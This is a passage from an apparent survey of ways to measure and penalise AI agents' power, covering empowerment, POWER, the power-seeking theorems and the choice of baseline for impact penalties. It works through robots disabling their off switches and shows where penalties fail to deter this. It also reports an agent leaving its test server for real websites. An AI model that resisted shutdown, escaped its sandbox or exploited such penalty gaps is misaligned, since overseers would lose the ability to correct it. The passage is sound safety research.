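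Another objection, from Turner and colleagues, is that empowerment is too sensitive to how designers encode the agent's actions. They give no example, but a simple robot can illustrate the problem. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, an agent's empowerment can't exceed the number of steps multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. A robot that can only move up, down, left or right has at most 2 bits over one step. Now suppose the designers leave the robot and the floor unchanged, but replace the four moves with 16 commands of the form "drive to cell 7" and count each as a single action. The robot's empowerment over one step is now 4 bits.

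Giving the robot two names for the same command would not change its empowerment, because actions with the same effect count as one. The problem is that empowerment over a fixed number of actions depends on how much the designers pack into each action. This matters in practice for an agent that operates a computer, where one action might be a keystroke or a whole program. Measuring empowerment over a fixed length of time instead would solve the problem for the robot, which can reach the same cells in a minute under either encoding.

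Somebody still has to choose the time horizon. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) points out that this choice is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount factor. It also shows that empowerment may never converge as the horizon grows. Suppose a robot starts in a central hall with 16 rooms opening off it and has to move on every step. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the rooms, which gives it 4 bits of empowerment, but after an even number it must be back in the hall, which gives it 0.

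Two situations can also have the same empowerment over every horizon even though one gives the agent more control. Suppose the robot goes through one of two doors and then parks for good in one of two bays. In one building, each door leads only to its own bay, while in the other the robot can reach either bay from either door, so it can choose the door and the bay separately. In both buildings, its empowerment is 1 bit over one step and 1 bit over two.

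*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* suggests that measuring control over the whole path, instead of only the final state, might fix such cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment over whole paths. The building with the free choice of bay has four possible paths, or 2 bits, against 1 bit in the other building. However, the number of paths can keep growing with the number of steps, so the result still depends on how far ahead the designers look.

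### Losing one option and gaining another

Even with a sensible choice of actions and horizon, empowerment measures only how many options an agent has. Krakovna and colleagues found that a penalty on losses of empowerment would miss some side effects for this reason. In their example, a conveyor belt is carrying away some sushi, and the agent takes the sushi off and puts a vase on the belt in its place. The vase is destroyed, but the agent can now do things with the sushi. If the gain in options matches the loss, the agent's empowerment stays the same and the penalty for destroying the vase is zero.

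Counting gains as well as losses would not help, because they cancel out before anyone compares the totals. AUP and relative reachability avoid this by comparing each goal or state separately before adding up the differences.

The same cancellation could hide a loss of control by the overseers. Suppose the robot gives up access to one corner of the warehouse and gains access to the room with its off switch. It can still reach 16 places, so its empowerment is still 4 bits. The designers could expand the description of the state to include whether the switch works. The robot's new ability to break the switch would then raise its empowerment, but only by about as much as an ability to turn on a desk lamp would.

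### Estimates for language-model agents

An agent browsing the web could reach too many states to list, so *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a version of empowerment from records of what agents saw and did. Its method, EELMA, turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and trains a model to distinguish what happened later in the same run from events in other runs. If knowing the agent's action makes this much easier, the action had a lot of influence on the future. The calculation uses no goals or rewards.

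Song and colleagues first tested the estimates on text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate the quantity directly. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct values. They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on imitation websites. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher estimates tended to earn more reward.

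The test closest to a gain in power used an online shop's administration pages. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its task. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimate of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The method gave valid details the higher estimate even though nothing in it marked logging in as important, which is good evidence that a measure without goals can pick out at least one real gain in access.

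Other results were harder to interpret. One Qwen model did badly on an imitation of Reddit but still had a high estimate, because in 40% of its runs it left the test server and visited real websites. Song and colleagues treat this as an overestimate of the agent's capability, but for someone worried about power, it looks more like a useful warning. In a customer-service test, however, small models got high estimates by inventing invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages but gave them no useful control.

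Song and colleagues suggest using the estimates to monitor agents, but do not use them as a penalty. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to penalise a language-model agent for its own empowerment. Heitzig and Potham, for example, would have AI systems increase the power of humans instead.

Negating these estimates would not be enough to penalise an agent's power. Klyubin and colleagues take the maximum over everything the agent could do, while EELMA uses only the choices it actually makes. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation has zero empowerment by EELMA's measure, because its actions are completely predictable. It could hold the shop's administrator password without incurring any penalty. To penalise power that an agent has but doesn't use, designers would need to estimate the maximum, including for actions the agent has never tried. The agent's own beliefs may not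 be enough for this. *Active Inference* (2026), which uses empowerment to study agency in AI systems, distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. A penalty based on the agent's beliefs would miss any power it had gained but not yet noticed.

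## Can power be measured as the ability to achieve many goals?

Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control what happens, even where the differences matter to nobody. AUP avoids that problem by using goals, but its result depends on the few auxiliary goals that the designers choose. An obvious remedy is to average over a very large collection of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and his co-authors do this with a measure they call POWER, capitalised to distinguish it from the everyday word. They take the idea from philosophers who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

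### An average over many goals

To calculate the POWER of a state $s$, designers choose a probability distribution $D$ over reward functions and average the state's attainable utility, $V_R(s)$, over all of them, with two adjustments:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts a discounted total into an average reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

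Suppose the factory robot is in a hall with three rooms. It has to enter one of them on its next step, and then it stays there for good. Each goal gives every place a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. One such goal might give the rooms 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The robot does best in the third room, where it earns 0.9 on every later step. With γ = 0.9, that is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 brings it back to 0.9. So for each goal the calculation returns the highest of the three rewards, and POWER is the average of that highest number over all goals. The highest of three random numbers is below $x$ only if all three are, which has probability $x^3$, so the average is

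$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^3)\,dx = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

A switched-off robot can only stay off, so for each goal the calculation returns that goal's reward for being off. This reward is a single random number that averages 1/2, so the robot's POWER is 0.5, compared with 0.75 in the hall. With $n$ outcomes that are equally quick to reach, POWER is $n/(n+1)$, so two outcomes give 2/3 and 16 give about 0.94.

A switched-off robot still scores 0.5 because being off is treated here as an outcome like any other, and some goals reward it. The off-switch examples for AUP instead assumed that all reward stops at shutdown. A penalty on changes in POWER can still work, because it uses only differences. Disabling the switch just before a shutdown would change the robot's POWER by 0.25.

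POWER also handles two cases that cause trouble for empowerment. In the hall with 16 rooms, where empowerment jumps between 4 bits and 0 as the horizon grows, POWER converges to one value as γ approaches 1. POWER also differs between the two buildings that have the same empowerment. At γ = 0.9, it is about 0.67 in the building where the robot can choose its door and its bay separately, compared with 0.65 in the building where each door leads only to its own bay.

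For a patient agent, the penalty for ordinary reversible moves would also be close to zero. If an agent can move from one state to another and straight back, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two states differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. But the 0.25 for disabling the switch stays the same however patient the agent is.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

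Turner and his co-authors use POWER to study instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as resources and staying switched on. They wanted to prove that most goals favour keeping options open, which requires a definition of "most".

Suppose the robot in the hall can also shut itself down, and its goal assigns a reward of 1 to being off and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to the three rooms. It does best by shutting down. But there are 24 ways to distribute those four rewards among the four states, and being off gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the robot does better by staying on. The paper defines "most" by this kind of count, which can start from any reward function, rearranges its rewards among the states, and tallies how many of the resulting versions favour each choice.

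The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the first room turns every version in which shutting down is best into one in which going to the first room is best. Shutting down can therefore never be best in more versions than the first room alone, and the versions in which one of the other two rooms is best add to the total for staying on.

The theorems extend this argument to larger worlds. They require the futures open to the agent after one choice to contain a copy of those open after another, meaning that swapping the labels of some states would make the second set part of the first. If the two sets also meet some conditions on how they connect, at least as many versions of any reward function favour the first choice as the second, and the same holds for which choice leads to more POWER. Exact copies are hard to find in realistic worlds, but agents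 that care only about their average reward in the long run need only a weaker condition, which covers just the patterns they could keep up for ever. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Under most scoring rules, including ones very different from the real one, it would therefore be best not to die at once.

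These results assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it acts optimally. The paper acknowledges that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and it states that it does not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Its count also weights every rearranged reward function equally, although designers are much more likely to write some than others.

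The most powerful position isn't always the best one to head for, either. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a position with three lasting outcomes and a POWER of 3/4, while going north-east leads to a position with only two of those outcomes and a POWER of 2/3. For two-thirds of random goals, the best outcome is one of the two available from both positions, and going north is a longer way to reach it. An agent with such a goal has no reason to seek the extra power, so a penalty on gaining it wouldn't leave the agent worse off.

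### The choice of goals

POWER depends on which goals the designers include and how much weight they give each one. In an extreme case from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the only goal included is to be switched off, so a switched-off robot has the highest possible POWER.

Less contrived choices of goals also make a large difference. Suppose there are 20 places where the robot could end up, and it can reach some of them in one step. The table compares the random rewards used so far with two other collections of goals. In one, each goal rewards only one place, and in the other, each goal rewards every place except one.

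| Places within reach, out of 20 | Random rewards | One good place | One bad place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1 |

If the robot gets keys that let it reach 16 places instead of 3, its POWER rises by 0.19 with random rewards, by 0.65 if each goal has one good place, and not at all if each goal has one bad place. The keys don't reduce the robot's power under any of these three collections of goals, but the size of the increase, and therefore of the penalty, depends on which collection is used.

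Sometimes they disagree about the direction too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a pair of options to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict which situation an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

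An agent that is easy to please is happy with nine of the ten outcomes. It prefers the first option, which guarantees it a good outcome, to the second, which gives it one 11 times in 12. An agent that is hard to please wants only one of the ten, and prefers the second option because it gives a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Which option confers more power on average depends on the mix of goals designers average over, and the options themselves don't determine the right mix. With equal numbers of the two kinds, the second option confers more power, by 0.58 to 0.56. If three-quarters of the goals are easy to please, the first confers more, by 0.78 to 0.75.

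Tarsney partly answers his own result. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good, so the choice of goals matters least for the takeovers that worry people most. But an agent may approach such a position through many smaller gains, and the ranking of each gain can still depend on how the goals are weighted.

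### Benign aims and harmless dreams

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to treating these theorems as evidence that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. In the theorems' sense, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals. Agents would unsurprisingly want that, even if their aims were wholly benign, such as benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. But catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power almost regardless of the harm to others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

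Part of this objection matters less for a penalty than for a forecast, because an agent that sincerely wants to save the whales may be slightly wrong about how, and its overseers may still need to correct it. But the objection weakens the general case for penalising gains in power. According to the catastrophic convergence conjecture, power-seeking is the usual route to catastrophe, but the theorems can't show how often an agent that wants more options would harm anyone to get them.

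Like AUP, a penalty on POWER would count gains that harm nobody. In Tarsney's example, some friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them proposed. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, but not at the others' expense.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting rearranged goals. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most rearrangements would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same could be true of a capable AI system with reasonable training.

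*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* anticipates some of this. It accepts that designers try to write good reward functions, but argues that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. Turner's thesis later extended the results from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures that can be redirected towards different goals by changing their parameters. It also showed that a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake. This answers the complaint that real agents aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's, because the share of possible settings that lead to power-seeking is not the probability that training will produce one of them.

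His most awkward objection for a measure of power concerns a place he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single off state with a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, its futures contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. The designers could then make the agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the states in Dreamland are so alike, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents would want.

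With random rewards and 100 dream states, a robot in Dreamland has a POWER of 100/101, or about 0.99, compared with 0.75 in the hall with three rooms. A penalty on gains in POWER would therefore discourage the robot from entering Dreamland, where it can do no harm. Designers could fix this by requiring each goal to give all the dream states the same reward, which would reduce POWER there to 0.5. But they would then be deciding which differences matter, and POWER was attractive partly because it seemed not to need that judgement.

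### Comparing futures without weights

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) first compares the power of two positions without using a distribution over goals. One position gives at least as much power as another if every future open to the second is also open to the first. A future here means how much of its time an agent spends in each state and what it does there, with later time counting for less. This condition holds exactly when the first position is at least as good as the second for every possible goal.

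The comparison leaves many pairs unranked. Oberman gives the example of a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who is mobile. The first might be able to pay for a new library but not visit a friend by the sea, while the second could do the reverse. Neither has every future that the other has, so neither counts as more powerful.

POWER and empowerment both reduce a set of futures to a single number. Any such number that never falls when new futures become available is consistent with Oberman's ordering wherever that ordering applies. For pairs that the ordering doesn't rank, the result depends on a further choice in how the number is defined. For example, the wealthy person has more POWER than the mobile person if most of the goals in the average need money, but less if most of them need travel.

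Oberman also objects that POWER doesn't distinguish control from luck. A state that gives high reward whatever the agent does has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing there. The random rewards used above avoid this problem because they favour no state over another, but it can arise when designers use more realistic goals. If most of those goals favour being indoors, a robot gains POWER when somebody carries it inside.

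The ordering is too strict to serve as a penalty by itself. Tarsney, who defines a similar ordering over the probabilities of final outcomes, notes that real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others. A penalty that applied only to ranked changes would therefore rarely apply. For example, if an agent took control of the whole factory but also burned one irreplaceable photograph, its old and new positions would be unranked, and it would receive no penalty.

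Discounting makes Oberman's version even stricter. A running robot needs at least one step to switch itself off, so a robot that is already off does slightly better at the goal of being off as much as possible. Under his definition, the running robot therefore doesn't have more power than the one that is off. Oberman mostly compares the same person in the same situation, under more or less influence from an adviser, so this problem doesn't affect his results. Tarsney's version avoids the problem by ignoring how long an outcome takes.

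### What a penalty needs from a measure

Penalising a change in power doesn't always require ranking the positions before and after it. Suppose two equally weighted goals require money and travel respectively. A wealthy person can achieve 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and a mobile person the reverse. Both average 0.5, so moving from one position to the other leaves POWER unchanged. AUP detects the move because it averages the absolute change for each goal, which is 0.8 here. The size of that number still depends on the choice of goals.

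Besides ranking clear cases correctly, a useful measure has to meet four practical requirements. First, designers must be able to compute it from a model the agent has learned, since nobody can list every state of a real factory. POWER is an average over infinitely many goals, so designers would have to estimate it from a sample of them. With ten random goals, the estimate for the hall with three rooms would typically be off by about 0.06, which is small enough for measuring a change of 0.25 but too large for measuring one of 0.02.

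The numbers also have to be comparable across states, because the agent adds up penalties from many situations and weighs them against the same primary reward. If 0.2 means a serious change in the warehouse and a trivial one in the office, no single λ will suit both.

A penalty should also reflect the size of a change, which is a separate requirement. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the press in the world with six states. If the designers add a desk lamp that can be working or burnt out, the world has 12 states. Breaking the press still puts half of them out of reach, but so does burning out the lamp for good, so the two penalties are equal.

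Finally, the measure has to work for agents that don't act optimally. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives the example of a lottery. Some policy would choose the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. The paper therefore defines a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows, so the agent gains power as it learns.

The difference affects which changes a penalty would count. Suppose the robot is outside a locked control room that opens with a code. Under a measure based on optimal policies, the robot can already enter, so its power doesn't change when it finds the code on a note. Under a measure based on what the robot knows, its power increases. However, this second measure also rises with most other useful things the robot learns, and it is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own abilities.

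The table applies these requirements to four measures. The survival goal is the auxiliary goal from the off-switch example, which rewards the robot for still running.

| Measure | Computable from a learned model | Comparable across states | Sensitive to size | Sound for agents that aren't optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of control | Roughly; estimates from behaviour miss unused options | Only with the same kinds of action and the same horizon | No; one button for a million houses is one bit | No; it includes actions whose effects the agent doesn't know |
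| Reachability | Hard in large worlds; it needs a value for every pair of states | Partly; it depends on how designers divide up the states | No; a lamp can count as much as a press | No; it assumes the quickest route to every state |
| Random auxiliary goals | Yes; one set of Q-values for each goal | Yes, if the goals and their scale stay the same | Partly; it depends on what the goals reward | Partly; learned Q-values reflect what the agent knows, including its mistakes |
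| Survival goal | Yes; a single set of Q-values | Yes | Only for changes in the risk of shutdown | Partly, for the same reason |

Random auxiliary goals do best overall, mainly because an agent can learn Q-values without a list of states, but they may have little to do with what the designers fear. A survival goal tracks shutdown much more directly, but its score barely changes after a broken press, or after a stolen password that makes the robot no harder to switch off. An agent might also find ways to gain power while keeping its survival score steady.

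Designers could add a survival goal to the auxiliary set of random goals. If the penalty is an average over 20 random goals and one survival goal, the survival goal has less than a twentieth of the weight. That hardly matters if the random goals also lose all their reward at shutdown. If they don't, as with a goal that rewards an intact press, the designers would have to give survival more weight and would need their own reasons for choosing the amount.

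## Compared with what is a change in power measured?

A measure of power gives a number for one situation, so measuring a change means comparing the situation an action leads to with a baseline situation. When an overseer is about to switch off the factory robot, hiding from her counts as a large gain in power under one baseline. Under another, hiding counts as no change and the shutdown counts as a loss.

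Most proposals use one of three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at the present step, given everything it has done so far. AUP uses the stepwise version, so its formula compares the Q-value of an action with that of doing nothing.

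Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about why the world is suited to achieving the right goal. The starting-state baseline fits a world that people had already arranged well when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline fits a world that was going well without the agent, including whatever people were about to do next. The stepwise baseline fits a world in which people keep adjusting things in response to the agent.

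### Saving the sushi

An agent that is penalised for every difference from the starting state loses reward even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. It may be able to avoid the penalty by preventing those changes.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries the sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, which it can reach just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer do anything with it, so the agent has fewer options than at the start. A starting-state baseline therefore gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

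This is called interference, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines it exactly. A penalty creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, the agent can do better than it would by following the default course of action, such as standing still. The inaction baseline creates no such incentive in the restaurant, because the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too. The paper proves that comparing with the default removes the incentive for its own measure, provided that chance plays no part.

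The incentive arises easily when an agent earns reward for keeping its options open, with no baseline. Suppose one possible future task needs the sushi uneaten and another needs it gone. The agent can get rid of the sushi later but can't bring it back once it is gone. Under the paper's formula with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has a reason to save the sushi unless the second task is at least ten times as likely as the first.

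### Putting the vase back

Armstrong and Levinstein used an early form of the inaction baseline, the world in which nobody had turned the AI on. To make that comparison definite, they imagined an activation signal with a very small chance of not getting through. Later work mostly uses a simpler version, in which the agent is on but does nothing at every step. As Lindner and colleagues note, the two versions can differ because an agent's presence can affect what happens, as when people walk round a robot that is standing still.

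This baseline causes trouble when the task is to save something. In another of Krakovna's examples, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. The rescued vase is therefore a difference from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step while the vase survives.

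Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase and a penalty of 0.2 for each step the vase stays intact. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the vase safe for ever brings a total penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent ends up with −1. If it puts the vase back on the belt straight away and the vase breaks after two steps, the total penalty is only 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38, and the agent ends up with 0.62. Doing nothing would earn 0. The best plan is therefore to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then destroy it, which researchers call offsetting.

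The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt. The agent is penalised once, when it takes the vase off. At the next step, the baseline includes a safe vase, because the vase would stay safe if the agent did nothing. Putting it back would therefore incur a new penalty.

But sometimes people want an agent to undo what it has done. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Even a stepwise penalty that predicts the damage applies when the agent opens the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by closing the door. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by Krakovna under her forum name, gives a more alarming case. A car accelerates towards its destination and will then roll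 through a red light and into a pedestrian unless it brakes. The penalty for the collision applies when the car accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and the agent may even incur a penalty for stopping.

| Baseline | Takes the sushi off the belt | Puts the rescued vase back | Has a reason to close the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never having acted | No | Yes | Yes |
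| Doing nothing at this step | No | No | No |

### How each baseline treats a shutdown

In the earlier off-switch example, an overseer will press the switch at the end of this step unless the robot disables it now. Suppose the robot has also been putting crates in the wrong bay. Its only auxiliary goal is staying on, so its attainable utility is 10 if it can keep running and 0 if it is off. The penalty is the absolute value of the change in attainable utility.

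| Baseline | Penalty for letting the shutdown happen | Penalty for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10 | 0 |
| Never having acted, if the overseer would have come anyway | 0 | 10 |
| Never having acted, if she is coming because of the crates | 10 | 0 |
| Doing nothing at this step | 0 | 10 |

Measuring change from the starting state favours resisting shutdown. The robot was running when it started, so shutdown counts as a loss of power, while resisting keeps its power as it was. Comparing with the present moment has the same fault. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner wrote that he liked the idea of using the current state as the baseline and often came back to it, but that it seemed to give an agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown.

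The inaction baseline works for a shutdown that would have happened anyway, such as one for scheduled maintenance. It fails when overseers respond to something the agent did. If the robot had never moved a crate, nobody would have come to switch it off, so the comparison robot is still running and the real one is penalised for being off. This flaw is serious because overseers usually correct an agent in response to what it has done. The stepwise baseline includes the crates the robot has already misplaced and the overseer who is already on her way. Of the three baselines, only this one reliably counts resistance as a gain in power, at least when the shutdown is imminent.

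### A shutdown two steps away

If the robot instead has two steps to disable the switch before it is turned off, it can wait for one step and still escape shutdown. Turner and colleagues use this case to show what a single-step comparison leaves out.

If the robot disables the switch now, its Q-value for staying on is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it does nothing now, the best policy for staying on is to disable the switch at the next step, and they give that a Q-value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real choice is between running for ever and being off, and the penalty for that should be 10. (Strictly, the robot is also running while it waits, which adds 1 to the second figure and reduces the penalty to 0.)

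The error arises because attainable utility is defined as if, after one idle step, the agent will do whatever best serves the auxiliary goal. Here that means disabling the switch, so the baseline includes the act the penalty is meant to deter. When the penalty was 10, any penalty weight λ above about 0.073 deterred the robot. With a penalty of 1, the weight would need to exceed 0.73, and with a penalty of 0, no weight would deter it.

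The fix is to project both branches forward before comparing them. In one branch, the robot disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps. In the other, it does nothing from the beginning. At the end, the robot's attainable utility is 10 in the first branch, where it is still running, and 0 in the second, where it has been switched off, so the penalty is 10 − 0 = 10. These projections, called inaction rollouts, also account for ordinary delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, but it breaks later in the rollout.

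A comparison at one later moment misses anything that happens after that moment. If the agent looks nine steps ahead and the shutdown is due in twenty, both branches end with a running robot and the penalty is 0. Krakovna and colleagues therefore combine the comparisons at every later step, giving less weight to those further away. They replace the value of a state with its rollout value:

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(s_k)$$

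where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ further steps of doing nothing. If the robot disables the switch, $V$ is 10 at every step and the rollout value is 10. If it waits, $V$ is 10 for the one moment when it could still escape and 0 afterwards, which gives a rollout value of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The penalty is 9. For a shutdown due in twenty steps, the same calculation gives about 1.35, so the robot still pays something for disabling the switch early.

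Rollouts require the agent to have a model that predicts what happens when it does nothing. They also treat every action as if it were the agent's last. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the projection, can't control its landing. They suggest projecting the agent's actual policy instead. That would be fairer to plans that take several steps, but assuming the agent does nothing further has some merit when overseers may really stop it partway through a plan.

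### Letting the agent clean up after itself

Rollouts don't solve the open-door problem, because the agent is still penalised for opening the door and gains nothing by closing it. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues recommends returning to the inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it, then putting the vase back on the belt loses more reward than it avoids in penalty.

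Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also make it ignore later side effects. Many tasks have no clear end. And an agent that goes on earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being shut down. The last objection seems the most damaging here, since the inaction baseline can already make accepting a shutdown look like a loss.

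As a compromise for tasks that give rewards only occasionally, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. Once the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, the comparison world contains a safe vase. On the way to the shop, the agent has not yet received a reward, so the door is still closed in the comparison world and the agent has a reason to close the real one. But if the robot misplaces a crate without receiving a reward and an overseer comes to stop it, the comparison world is still one in which she had no reason to come.

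Naiff and Goel also favour a middle course. Their agent chooses a plan for a limited number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same number of steps. It would then reverse its recent side effects but have no reason to reverse changes it made long ago. They think reversing old changes is the more dangerous kind of offsetting, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. Lindner and colleagues would instead have the agent work out which later states are consequences of completing its task, and leave only those in place. This requires a causal model of the task, and they have no general method for tasks without a definite goal state.

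### When doing nothing is dangerous

Every version that relies on inaction assumes that the agent can safely do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is false when the agent is driving on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in a car that would have crashed anyway. Rollouts make little difference, because every branch ends in a crash soon after the agent lets go of the wheel. An absolute penalty over a single step wrongly penalises the agent for steering round a bend, because steering preserves abilities that the crash would have destroyed and so counts as a gain in power. The inaction baseline can fail here too, for instance if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

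Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues treats it as what happens by default, whether or not that is good, and uses it only to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. A commenter on Vika's post asked whether a baseline in which somebody dies should count against the agent. She replied that if the person would have died without the agent being deployed, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. Lindner and colleagues think that the baseline should be a policy that is actually safe. For the car, they seem to be right. Following the road is a much better reference than letting go of the wheel, and neither policy interferes with an off switch.

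Writing such a policy for every task is difficult. Experts could design one by hand, but that takes time and isn't always possible. In the same comments, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy that behaves normally and using it in place of inaction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let designers name a conservative action for each state, such as doing nothing, deferring to someone else, or taking the option that does the least harm by some known measure. Their penalty adds up the differences between a set of evaluators' scores for the agent's action and for the conservative one. A car can then have a sensible default, but a heavy enough penalty makes the agent choose the conservative action every time, so the method is only as safe as that action.

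*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids the crash differently. Its version of AUP is for agents that can't see the whole state of the world, and it compares the agent's beliefs before and after an action. The reference is an imaginary action, unavailable to the agent, that leaves the world exactly as it is. A frozen world is close to the current-state baseline that worried Turner, but Nayebi doesn't rely on the penalty to make the agent accept shutdown. Separate rewards for deferring to the human and for keeping the switch working outweigh the impact penalty, which in turn outweighs the task reward.

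### Predicting the overseers

Any baseline that includes other people depends on a guess about what they will do. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent standing still in a room where, 10% of the time, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person does this, and should avoid breaking the vase itself when no one comes in. A baseline that averages over both cases gives the agent the wrong incentives.

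The same mistake would penalise a robot for obedience. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an overseer will switch the robot off. Averaged over both possibilities, the attainable utility of a robot that does nothing is 9. If the overseer comes and the robot lets her press the switch, its attainable utility is 0, so it receives a penalty of 9 even though it did nothing. According to the paper, it would be better to compare each outcome with what would have happened on that occasion. A simulation can do this by replaying the same random numbers, but the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to do it anywhere else.

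Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities, for a different reason. In a chaotic world, any movement may eventually change the weather, so two exact histories would differ greatly everywhere. Most of these differences would disappear if the range of outcomes likely after an action were compared with the range likely after inaction. The two recommendations are compatible, because the problem in the room with the vase comes from comparing a single outcome with an average. AUP compares one average with another, so doing nothing always has a penalty of 0.

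The agent still calculates both averages with its own model. If the robot wrongly expects the overseer to leave it running, it calculates that disabling the switch changes nothing, and the penalty is 0. A capable agent might also change what happens when it does nothing, for example by building a subagent that keeps working while the agent is idle.

### Power the agent already has

If the designers give the robot a master key on its first day, none of the three baselines penalises it for having the key, because the key is also there in the starting state, in the world where the robot has never acted, and in the world where it does nothing at this step. The exception is Armstrong and Levinstein's original version, if designers combine it with a measure of the agent's own power. That version compares the robot with one that nobody turned on, which has no power, so everything the real robot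 can do counts as a gain. But the robot could then remove the penalty by switching itself off.

One reply is that designers control how much power an agent starts with, so a penalty on changes only has to keep its power at that level. That is reasonable when the power comes from something like a key, but less so when it comes from abilities the designers don't fully know about.

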